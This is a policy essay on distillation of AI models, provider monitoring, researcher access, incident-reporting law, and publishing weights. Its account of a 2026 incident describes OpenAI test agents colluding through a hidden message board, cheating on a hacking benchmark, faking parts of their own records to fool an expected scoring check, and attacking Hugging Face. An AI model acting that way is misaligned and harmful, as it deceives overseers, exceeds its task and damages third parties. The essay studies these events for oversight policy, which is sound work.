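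It also gives providers a reason to hide a model's written reasoning. Users don't see reasoning that never leaves the provider's servers, so it is easier to defend as a secret than the answers are. Anthropic says that Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning. That looks more like taking something the owner withheld than collecting ordinary answers does, although Moonshot could still argue that it only asked questions.

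### What the defences do to oversight

Some defences against copying also help to catch dangerous users. After the campaigns it reported in February, Anthropic tightened its checks on education, security research and start-up accounts, the kinds most often opened fraudulently. It also built tools to detect coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts. In DeepSeek's case, it noticed identical patterns of use, coordinated timing and shared payment methods. Anthropic could use the same clues to find a fraudster who spreads requests for fake bank emails across many accounts.

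A company may therefore pay for better monitoring to protect its investment, and that monitoring also gives the public some protection. But distillers send an enormous number of mostly harmless prompts, so tools that look for bulk copying will miss someone planning an attack who sends only a handful of alarming ones. A provider worried mainly about competitors might also assign its best analysts to copying rather than to attacks. Stricter identity checks also burden honest students and small companies, as well as anyone with good reason to stay anonymous.

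A provider that hides a model's reasoning can still read it, but everyone else has less to inspect. Suppose an employer asks a model to choose between two job applicants. The written reasoning might show that the model counted one applicant's surname against them, while the answer names only the winner. The provider could check the reasoning after a complaint, but the applicant, the employer and a journalist could not. They would lose a useful clue rather than a full explanation, because written reasoning does not always accurately describe how a model reached its answer. Preventing copying is probably not the only reason to hide reasoning, since it may also contain material that the model would refuse to put in an answer.

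The recommendation to change suspected distillers' answers is riskier. SecureWorld explains that companies could vary the style, give a different but correct line of reasoning, or reduce the depth of the reasoning, without telling the customer. A distiller who knew about the change could switch to another account. But if the provider is wrong, an honest customer unknowingly gets a worse model than the one it paid for. A hospital that runs thousands of similar patient summaries through a model every night might well look like a distiller.

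The agencies want providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes. This works for evaluators the provider knows. But an evaluator who opens an ordinary account to test the model the public gets would send many similar prompts in a short time and could easily come under suspicion. The evaluator might then unknowingly publish results for a weakened model.

### The laboratories' own training data

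On 1 September 2026, a week before the advisory, the Justice Department filed a statement supporting OpenAI in its copyright dispute with the New York Times and other publishers. The department argued that training a model on copyrighted text is fair use, an exception in American law that allows some copying without permission, and called OpenAI's training "exceedingly transformative". Klaassen (2026) objects in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox* that Washington describes American companies' training on the world's writing as fair use but Chinese companies' training on American models' output as a malicious attack.

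The two positions are technically consistent, because fair use is a defence to copyright infringement, while the advisory is about evaded restrictions and broken terms of use. But this argument is awkward for developers that may themselves have broken websites' terms when they collected training text. On copyright alone, a novelist has a stronger claim against OpenAI than OpenAI has against DeepSeek, because the novelist wrote the book, while a model's answers may have no human author. If they have none, copyright doesn't protect them, and nobody needs a fair use defence to copy them.

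The developers' better argument is about security. Anthropic thinks that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that people could therefore use the copies for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons, and foreign governments could use them militarily. Kratsios made a similar point in April about copiers who deliberately remove protections.

A student model can learn refusals from its teacher if the training examples include them. But a set of repaired computer programs would contain very few refusals, and a distiller can easily delete those. The UK's AI Security Institute found that DeepSeek V4-Pro's refusals were easy to get past. This fits Anthropic's prediction but does not show that distillation was the cause, because every developer decides how much safety training to do, whichever teacher model it used.

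The security argument also covers only some of the copying. It is strong for hacking skills but weak for customer service dialogue, which the agencies say Alibaba distilled. It would apply equally to an American company that copied a rival's model and released the result without safeguards. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that companies in the industry commonly distill other AI systems for legitimate work, but the advisory names only Chinese companies.

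## Researchers' access and incident reporting laws, 2024 to 2026

Much of what the public knows about the misuse of hosted models comes from the companies that host them. For example, Anthropic counted the accounts it banned, and OpenAI decided what to reveal about the Tumbler Ridge shooter. A provider that holds the only copies of the weights and the logs can watch its users closely, but outsiders cannot easily check how well it does this or what its models do inside the company. Since 2024, researchers have argued for more access, and legislators have begun to require reports of serious incidents. A break-in by OpenAI's own agents in July 2026 tested both efforts.

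### What a tester can learn

Suppose a tester wants to know how well a provider prevents its model from writing fifty emails that pretend to come from a bank. With an ordinary account, the tester can send a thousand versions of the request and count the refusals, but even if the model refuses every time, another wording might work. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that queries alone are a poor basis for judging a model, because a tester who sees only the answers has no efficient way to find rare failures or explain them.

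Access to the weights makes it much faster to find prompts that get the model to comply. The tester can calculate how each small change to a prompt would affect the chance of compliance, and keep making the most effective changes. The tester can also briefly fine-tune a copy of the model. If a model that always refused to write scam emails soon writes excellent ones, its earlier training hid the ability without removing it. The hidden ability matters a great deal if someone might steal the weights, and less if they stay on the provider's servers.

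A tester cannot learn from the weights how the provider supervises its customers. To learn that, the tester needs records of how many accounts the classifiers flagged, how many of those a person reviewed, and how long a suspension took. Casper and colleagues call this kind of access "outside-the-box", a category that also includes the training data, the code and the developer's own test results.

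A provider can let auditors analyze a model without handing over the weights file. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could work through a special API or on the provider's premises, under confidentiality terms like those in other kinds of audit. Sharing a trade secret in confidence does not end its legal protection, but the law doesn't require a provider to give anyone this access.

### Testing without an invitation

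A researcher could test whether a provider catches fraudsters by opening an account and acting like a fraudster. This would probably break the usage policy, and if the provider's monitoring works, the researcher will lose the account. Some researchers also fear being sued for getting around a model's safeguards.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed that providers promise not to sue people, or suspend their accounts, for testing models in good faith and reporting flaws responsibly. Researchers need both promises, because immunity from lawsuits is of little use to someone who can't access the model.

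A fraudster can claim to be a researcher. A provider could ask universities to vouch for people, but that would leave out journalists and hobbyists.

In 2024, the US Copyright Office considered exempting AI research from the DMCA. It did not think that evading a model's trained refusals violated the law, so an exemption would have added little. Microsoft has since argued, in its suit over stolen API keys, that evading its filters did violate the DMCA, so researchers cannot be sure that courts will share the Office's view.

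A safe harbour would protect only research done by sending queries. It would not have helped anyone discover the July break-in, which did not involve OpenAI's customers.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had hacked into the download site Hugging Face. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the AI used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models.

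OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw, so many agents had unknowingly received impossible tasks, and they started looking for ways to cheat.

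The agents could install software from an internal store, which did not keep its users' activity separate. Some agents noticed traces of others there, and on 8 July one of them set up a message board by creating folders whose names contained messages. About 1,200 agents eventually used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they believed the scoring system would also read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained the flag in the wrong way. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not built that check, and the agents could have submitted their flags and passed. Instead, hundreds of them worked on deceiving the check they expected. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 700 were taking part in an attack on Hugging Face.

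Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the intrusion lasted about two and a half days and reached five customer datasets. Hugging Face concluded from its own investigation that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, found that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. The difference is fairly small, but it shows what internal access adds, because the victim of an attack has to infer the motive from activity on its own servers.

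A company can keep complete logs without anyone reading them in time to stop an attack. OpenAI had the weights and the prompts and could have stopped the agents at any moment, but according to Fortune (2026), it did not know at the time that they were hacking Hugging Face.

OpenAI had also switched off the classifiers that normally detect hacking, because they would have interfered with a test of hacking ability. METR thinks the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the attackers' actions. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available. The supervision OpenAI applies to its customers therefore did little to help it oversee this experiment.

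In about 7% of the transcripts that METR reviewed, an agent had also successfully faked part of its own record, which showed one command while the agent ran another. These fakes were small trials and easy to spot. METR found no case of an agent deleting or rewriting a log afterwards, but could not rule this out. By 19 July agents had gained administrator control of computers running the software store, and OpenAI did not copy the message board until the next day.

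### What the investigators could see

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, which providers often hide from customers.

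OpenAI chose the first transcripts, about 285 of them, by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a sample can show how the attack worked, but not reliably how the other agents on the board behaved. METR pointed out the gaps, and OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the board. METR estimates that it then had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity there during the week it studied. If OpenAI had invited the investigators only once, as it first planned, they would have had to rely on the company's selection.

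Many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so METR had AI agents read most of them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. OpenAI's classifiers initially interfered with the analysis, and the company had to provide access without them. The AI analysts made errors that METR took some time to notice. In one transcript, an agent submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project under an innocent description, and the analyst's summary did not make clear that the change was malicious. METR did not catch its AI analysts lying but was not confident that it would have noticed if they had.

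OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation, which excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own computers, and the company's response. The agreement let OpenAI remove any nonpublic information from METR's report except the general scope and terms of the work.

OpenAI removed material from the public version of METR's report partly to protect its intellectual property. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted the models' reasoning more than a hundred times, and OpenAI allowed thirty direct quotations in the public version. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained and used the research model, some figures about the length of the transcripts, and part of one agent's name. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, nothing OpenAI removed was important to METR's conclusions.

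That assurance is valuable, but METR acknowledges that it depends on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It says these concerns affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its findings.

METR has since called for deeper investigations. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to be able to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, interview staff, and search the training data for similar episodes. Researchers might also remove some of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. This would probably require at least partly retraining a model, so the developer would have to provide a lot of computing time as well as permission.

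### California's reporting law

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was the state's first law to require developers of large AI models to report critical safety incidents. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations, and it places further duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. As signed in September 2025, it requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

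The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. The Hugging Face attack clearly falls outside three of them.

| What the developer must report | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury | No reported death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk, such as an unsupervised cyberattack by a model | A cyberattack of this kind, but far too little harm |
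| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | A loss of control, but no reported death or injury |
| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

"Catastrophic" here means that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The last category does not require anyone to be hurt, but it excludes tests designed to provoke deception. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, and the agents faked records to fool what they thought was OpenAI's scoring system. One could also argue that hundreds of agents jointly attacking another company demonstrated a higher risk of catastrophe. However, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state considered the attack below the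 reporting threshold.

SB 53 does not require a developer to report the theft of a leading model's weights if nobody is hurt. Yet the thief could run the model without the provider's monitoring, and the file might spread widely before anyone is injured. An early report would give the authorities a better chance of limiting the damage. The law does require large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights. The provision that identifies which employees get whistleblower protection also uses a broader definition of an incident, which includes thefts that cause only loss of property.

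SB 53 also does not require providers to report ordinary misuse that they catch, such as a customer writing the fake bank emails. It would not have required OpenAI to tell the police about an account like the Tumbler Ridge shooter's, because what she did fits none of the law's four categories of reportable incident.

When a developer files a report, few people are likely to see it. The Office of Emergency Services or the Attorney General may send it to the governor, legislators, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets. The public cannot get it through a records request. CalMatters (2025) notes that even legislators may receive a version that omits anything a company calls a trade secret. From 2027, the office must produce an annual summary of the incidents without names or trade secrets.

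Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries might have contained some warning of what happened in July, but the office can show them only to staff with a specific need to know.

The duty to publish a safety framework gives outsiders more information and lets anyone compare a company's promises with what it publishes. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework, but only the Attorney General can take such a dispute to court. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a 2026 complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control. After a watchdog made a similar accusation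 about another model in February, OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53.

SB 53 prohibits a developer from punishing employees responsible for managing serious risks if they report those dangers to the authorities. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that outside evaluators get no such protection. An organisation like METR would have to consider that it might lose its access if it reported a danger to the state.

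### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Other states have followed California. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois that also deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, says SB 53 inspired both. It explains the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the means to check their claims. The Hugging Face attack exposed a weakness in public bodies' ability to check, because officials can hardly examine an incident that nobody has to report. The Carnegie report recommends making sure that the government learns enough about serious incidents.

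The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly than SB 53 does. Its definition covers serious harm to people's health, property or the environment and serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and does not require dozens of victims. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report such incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

Providers can show that they comply with the Act by following a code of practice, which also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of weights. Covering theft suits oversight through an API better than California's rule does, because theft ends the provider's control even if no one has been hurt yet. Reporting deadlines depend on the kind of harm. Officials who receive the reports must protect trade secrets, so providers can include confidential details without making them public.

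It is less clear whether the European rules would have covered the July attack. The Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the market, and most of the attacking agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

### Subpoenas and a lawsuit

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The next month Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), the order revived parts of a bill that Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. In November the governor's office announced the next steps towards mandatory standards.

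Attorney General Rob Bonta used older laws. He served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September and sued it on 16 November. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about its safety practices, and that its conduct is a public nuisance, meaning it interferes with rights the whole community shares. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

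The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to state investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. No court has tested the allegation, and the two totals may not count exactly the same kind of event. Still, the gap suggests that voluntary disclosure is a poor substitute for investigators who can demand answers.

OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and to its stronger safeguards.

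Bonta wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged violations. The civil penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The court orders would probably matter more, especially if they required outside monitoring or fuller disclosure.

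Other authorities are seeking information. Pennsylvania's attorney general joined a coalition of 15 states that demanded transparency from OpenAI about the breach. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, CBS News reported. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the agency was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives.

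Officials can subpoena records that no researcher could get through an API, but they usually do so only after they suspect something has gone wrong. The public may then have to wait for a complaint or settlement to learn what the officials found.

### Controlled disclosure and the case for confidentiality

There are good reasons not to publish everything investigators see. A model's written reasoning could help a competitor train its own model, and a precise account of how agents faked their records could help someone do it again. If the investigation concerns customers, the logs will contain the private conversations of people who did nothing wrong. Publishing reports could also compromise the response to an incident, a reason SB 53 gives for keeping them confidential. Companies might also write less down, or stop inviting investigators, if they expected everything to be published.

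Similar worries helped defeat a 2017 proposal by a New York City Council member to have city agencies publish the source code of their automated decision systems. Katyal recounts that critics warned of serious security risks, and the council eventually passed a much narrower law that only set up a task force.

But companies also use trade secrecy to avoid embarrassment. *From Trade Secrecy to Seclusion* (Graves and Katyal, 2021) collects cases in which companies claimed confidentiality for information such as workplace injuries and staff diversity. Graves and Katyal argue that courts should ask whether the information gives the company an advantage over its competitors, and make the company identify the secret precisely.

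Whether a competitor could use the information is a useful test of trade secret claims in the July investigation. OpenAI's method of training its research model is a conventional trade secret. Long extracts from the model's reasoning might also help a rival, though the case for withholding any particular sentence is weaker. The number of times OpenAI lost control of its agents would be very hard to defend as a secret, because it is difficult to see how a competitor could use it.

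Katyal's proposal for controlled disclosure, which would let people check secret code on restricted terms, is a compromise. With a hosted model, investigators could read the logs and run the model on the provider's premises. They would promise to keep the technical details confidential and would publish their conclusions.

METR's investigation came close to this, which is some evidence that the approach is practical. Its main weakness was that OpenAI chose the investigators, set the scope and had the final say on redactions. A legislature could give those decisions to a public body, much as American air accident investigators can examine a crash without the airline's permission. The provider could still object that a passage would reveal a secret, but it would have to justify the objection to that body.

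Such a body would need staff who understand AI models, and the companies it investigates can pay them far more. It would also need a lot of computing power, given how much METR used in six days. Sharing secrets with more people makes leaks more likely, and a government that can demand a provider's logs could misuse that power to spy on the provider's customers. For incidents like the July attack, which arose in a company's own tests, investigators could often avoid the spying risk by examining only the records of those tests. An inquiry into how a provider handles its customers' misuse would need stricter limits on whose conversations the investigators could read.

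## Publishing and withholding weights, 2025 to 2026

METR could study the models behind the July break-in only because OpenAI gave it access. Anyone can study published weights without permission, including a songwriter checking whether a model has memorized their lyrics. Developers may have no copyright in their weights, but the weights may still contain other people's text or pictures. If they do, a developer that publishes the weights could be distributing copies of those works.

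### Copies inside the weights

A language model is trained to predict the next word, and it can best predict the words of a famous song by memorizing them. A popular lyric may appear thousands of times in the training data, and each time training makes the correct next word a little more likely. Suppose the model gives the correct word a 99% chance at every point in a 100-word lyric. Software that picks words at random according to these chances will reproduce the lyric perfectly about 37% of the time (0.99 to the 100th power). Software that always picks the likeliest word will reproduce it every time. If a passage appeared only once in the training data, the correct word might have a 30% chance at each point, and a perfect copy would practically never appear.

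Researchers call this memorisation. The lyric is spread over many weights in the file that also help to produce other text, and nobody could find it by reading the numbers. In November 2025, courts in London and Munich ruled, a week apart, on whether such a file can count as a copy.

In the Munich case, GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI over song lyrics. The court found in *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* that versions 4 and 4o of ChatGPT contained the lyrics in reproducible form, and that this memorisation was a reproduction under copyright law. It also found that repeating the lyrics to a user was a further infringement. EU law has an exception that lets people copy works to analyse them by computer. Meese's *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (2025) reports that the court applied this exception to the copies made while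 assembling training data, but not to the training itself. *Groundbreaking Ruling* (2025), from CEPIC, an association of picture agencies, quotes the court's distinction between a model that only extracts information from its training data and one that takes over the data completely.

The photo agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped a key part of its case because, according to Tobitt (2025), it accepted that there was no evidence that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom. It continued with a claim of secondary infringement, which covers importing or distributing an "infringing copy". Getty argued that the model's weights were such a copy because making them in the United Kingdom would have infringed its copyright.

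The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that the law could apply to an intangible electronic item, according to Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its (secondary) copyright infringement claims*. But on the evidence, the weights had never contained or stored copies of Getty's photographs (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). Smith held that a model does not become an infringing copy just because it learned from infringing copies.

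The two rulings conflict less than they first appear to, because the facts differed. The models in the Munich case could reproduce the disputed lyrics, while the model in Smith's case, on the evidence, held no photographs. If a downloadable language model were shown to reproduce a song, Smith's reasoning would leave room for an English court to treat the file as an infringing copy. TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* finds parts of the Munich reasoning unconvincing and suggests that the EU's Court of Justice may eventually have to settle the question.

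Neither ruling is final. The German case went to Munich's Higher Regional Court, where it was still pending in September 2026. Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025 from a judge who saw "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and for software generally. If Getty's reading of the law prevails, a downloadable model could infringe British copyright because its developer trained it on photographs without permission, even if no trace of a photograph remains in its weights. Such a ruling could cover a large share of the models now available.

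### Distribution and recall

Getty's argument is much stronger against a downloadable model than against a hosted service. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that Stability AI's weights enter the United Kingdom only with the downloadable version. The web version runs on servers abroad, so nobody imports anything, and the firm presumes that a court would find no infringement in that case. A developer that lost such a case over downloads could keep serving British customers by withdrawing the download and continuing to host the model in another country.

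Hosting its own model did not protect OpenAI in Munich, because the court objected to both the lyrics in the model and the lyrics in its answers. But a company that hosts its model can still carry out a court's order. The court told OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany. OpenAI could comply by filtering the lyrics out of its answers and running the model from another country, or by training a new version without them. A filter alone would probably not be enough for a model on a German server, because the court treated the memorised text as a copy whether or not anyone asks for it.

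Under the Munich court's reasoning, if the model had been open-weight, every download would have given someone else a copy of the lyrics, and the developer might have been liable for distributing them. An insurer in Hamburg that ran the model on its own server would also have had an unlicensed copy, and GEMA could in principle have sued the insurer too.

A court could order the developer to take the file off its page. Copyright owners could also ask Hugging Face and similar sites to remove it. They would have a firmer basis than Meta had when it tried to stop the spread of LLaMA, because a songwriter can clearly own a lyric. A court would still have to accept that the lyric is in the file. None of this would remove the copy on Ben's computer or the renamed, fine-tuned version that Carla made from it.

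Copyright law therefore gives developers a second reason to withhold their weights, besides the weakness of their own rights in them. This reason has not been decisive so far, as companies in China and the United States kept publishing some of their best models after both rulings.

### Why developers publish anyway

Amazon published the weights of its model Ergo on 1 December 2026. Anthropic is subject to the same American law but does not publish Claude's weights. The companies' businesses are a more likely explanation for the difference than the law. Amazon rents out computers, and a free model gives people something to run on them, while Anthropic's main product is access to its model.

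The same pattern appears among the companies that defended open-weight models in July 2026, when the US government was considering a ban on Chinese ones. James (2026), in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, noted that none of the first signatories sold access to a leading closed model. They were chipmakers, server vendors, cloud operators, software firms, security companies and investors. Nvidia may well sell more chips when a company copies a rival's published model. OpenAI is a partial exception because it signed later, though it has also published some models.

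Price matters a great deal to the businesses that adopt these models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found in September that the best open-weight model scored three points below the closed leader on one widely used index, at 60% of the price. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to run an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, spending at least $5,000 on computing and operating costs for each, and neither it nor Airbnb had paid the models' developers anything.

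Publishing weights can benefit Alibaba indirectly. Wide use makes a model's name known and encourages other programmers to build tools for it, and some users will later pay for a hosted version. Publishing can also attract staff, which OpenAI told the NTIA in 2024 was one reason others release their weights. Some Chinese developers have begun to charge more directly. A report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on China (November 2026) describes new licences that require certain large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Like other licence terms, this requirement may not bind a company that got the weights from someone else.

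The Chinese government has its own reasons to want these models used abroad. According to the committees, China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy have described a strategy of using cheap exports to tie foreign users to Chinese technology. State funds and subsidised computing help developers bear heavy losses. The committees are not neutral observers of China, but the directive they cite is official policy.

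China's policy on open-weight models could change. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping urged the world to encourage open source, but *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that he also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster thinks the government has not decided how to balance the two aims. In October the government proposed new export controls on AI. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets the proposal as a reminder that Beijing could stop open models from leaving the country, not as a decision to do so. Export controls could keep the next Qwen model in China, but Airbnb would still have the current one.

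### The case for open weights

The July statement *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* had 32 signatories by the time China's state news agency summarized it in *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (Xinhua, 2026). The signatories concede that the risks are real, that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they argue that open weights are still worth having.

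Privacy is one of their better arguments. Airbnb runs Qwen on servers in the United States, so Alibaba does not see what Airbnb's guests write. Even the House committees accept that this greatly reduces the risk of user data going directly to China. A hospital or law firm could keep its documents from every AI company in the same way.

Airbnb itself can still read the messages and close the account of a guest who misuses the assistant, so some oversight remains. How much oversight is lost when a model is published therefore depends a good deal on who runs it, which can't be determined from download counts.

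Local control is a separate benefit from privacy. A customer who has built a product on a hosted model has to adapt if the provider raises its prices, changes the model or retires it, while someone with the weights can keep using the same version for years. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis on a phone with no signal. It also describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with hardly any commercial market. The broadcaster uses a licence meant to keep the recordings with the communities that gave them. A company that sells access to a general model has little reason to serve either group well.

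The signatories also argue that many independent teams will find more flaws than one company will. Research on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model by the Chinese developer Zhipu, supports this argument. By the end of October 2026, the US government's AI testing centre, Anthropic and the research group Epoch AI had each published work on how well it could hack. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's findings, includes a test on Firefox. Programmers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, and an attacker can work backwards from the fix to the flaw. GLM-5.3 did this for six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. A hosted model's safeguards might have blocked the same experiment, much as OpenAI's classifiers at first hindered METR's work.

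Inspection has limits, though. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data that the usual definition of open source AI requires. A tester can find out what such a model does, and even which weights are involved, but not what data it was trained on. The House committees also warn that a model may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss. Hosted models may do the same, but a tester with the weights has a better chance of detecting it.

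### Selected users first

Anthropic, by contrast, did not offer the public Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced on 7 April 2026 and considered unusually dangerous. Anthropic describes it as the first AI model that could build sophisticated cyber exploits from start to finish on its own. (An exploit is a program or method that uses a flaw to break into a system.) Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to cyber defenders it trusted, so that they could find flaws in critical software before attackers had anything similar. They found more than 10,000 flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published.

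This is a strict version of Shevlane's structured access, and it works better than a filter for hacking requests. A defender and a criminal may send the same request, for example to find a flaw in a web server and prove that it can be exploited. The provider cannot tell them apart by the prompt, but it may be able to by who they are and what they are responsible for. The provider also has far fewer accounts to watch, which keeps the number of false alarms manageable.

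Limiting access to a few selected organisations may also give a provider a small legal advantage. The provider can ask them to promise confidentiality, a promise that was missing in *Turret Labs* and that it could hardly ask of the general public. The model's capabilities would then be easier to defend as a trade secret than the visible capabilities of a product on general sale.

The drawback is that the provider decides who deserves protection first. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program, or a hospital in a country where the provider has no contacts, may need the model as much as a large bank does but be less likely to get it. A stolen login would presumably also be worth more to a criminal if the model is restricted than if anyone can buy access.

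### How long the head start lasts

All of this helps only until someone publishes weights for an equally capable model. Raschka (2026) measured this delay in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index that scores old and new models on the same scale. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337. The first closed model on public sale to reach that score, Claude Fable 5.1, had done so 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

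The 93-day gap slightly overstates how long only closed models had this ability. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, 64 days after a closed model had reached the same score. The gap has grown by a day each day since, and will until someone publishes the weights of a better model. By the same measure, on the day of release, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and DeepSeek's R1 was 130. So a given level of general ability has typically been available only from closed providers for about two to four months.

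Other measurements show a longer gap, especially for hacking. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch AI's index of cyber abilities and found that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. AISI found a somewhat shorter gap for two earlier models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and reported that the gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a much wider gap on those whose questions are not public. One likely reason is that developers, deliberately or not, train their models on material that resembles the public questions.

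| Source | What it measured | How far open-weight models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various abilities, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
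| *How far behind are open models?* | Various abilities, private tests | 8 to 10 months |

Raschka counts only closed models that the public could use, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. This omission matters more when developers release models to selected users first. For example, a developer might give selected defenders a model that is good at finding flaws in hospital software on 1 March and put it on sale on 1 June. If another company published the weights of an equally good model on 1 September, Raschka's method would give a lag of 92 days. But providers could have supervised use of the ability from 1 March, 184 days before anyone could download a model that had it.

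It does not follow that the selective stage added 92 days. If the developer had instead sold the model to everyone on 1 March, and the open-weight model had still appeared on 1 September, supervised use would also have lasted 184 days. The selective stage would only have changed who had the model in the spring. It lengthens the supervised period in two situations:

- The developer would otherwise have given the model to nobody before June. Selective release then gives defenders three extra months of use.
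- The open-weight developer depends on distillation and needs, say, three months of access to the original. A public launch on 1 March would then lead to a copy on 1 June. By keeping the copier out until 1 June, the original developer postpones the copy to 1 September.

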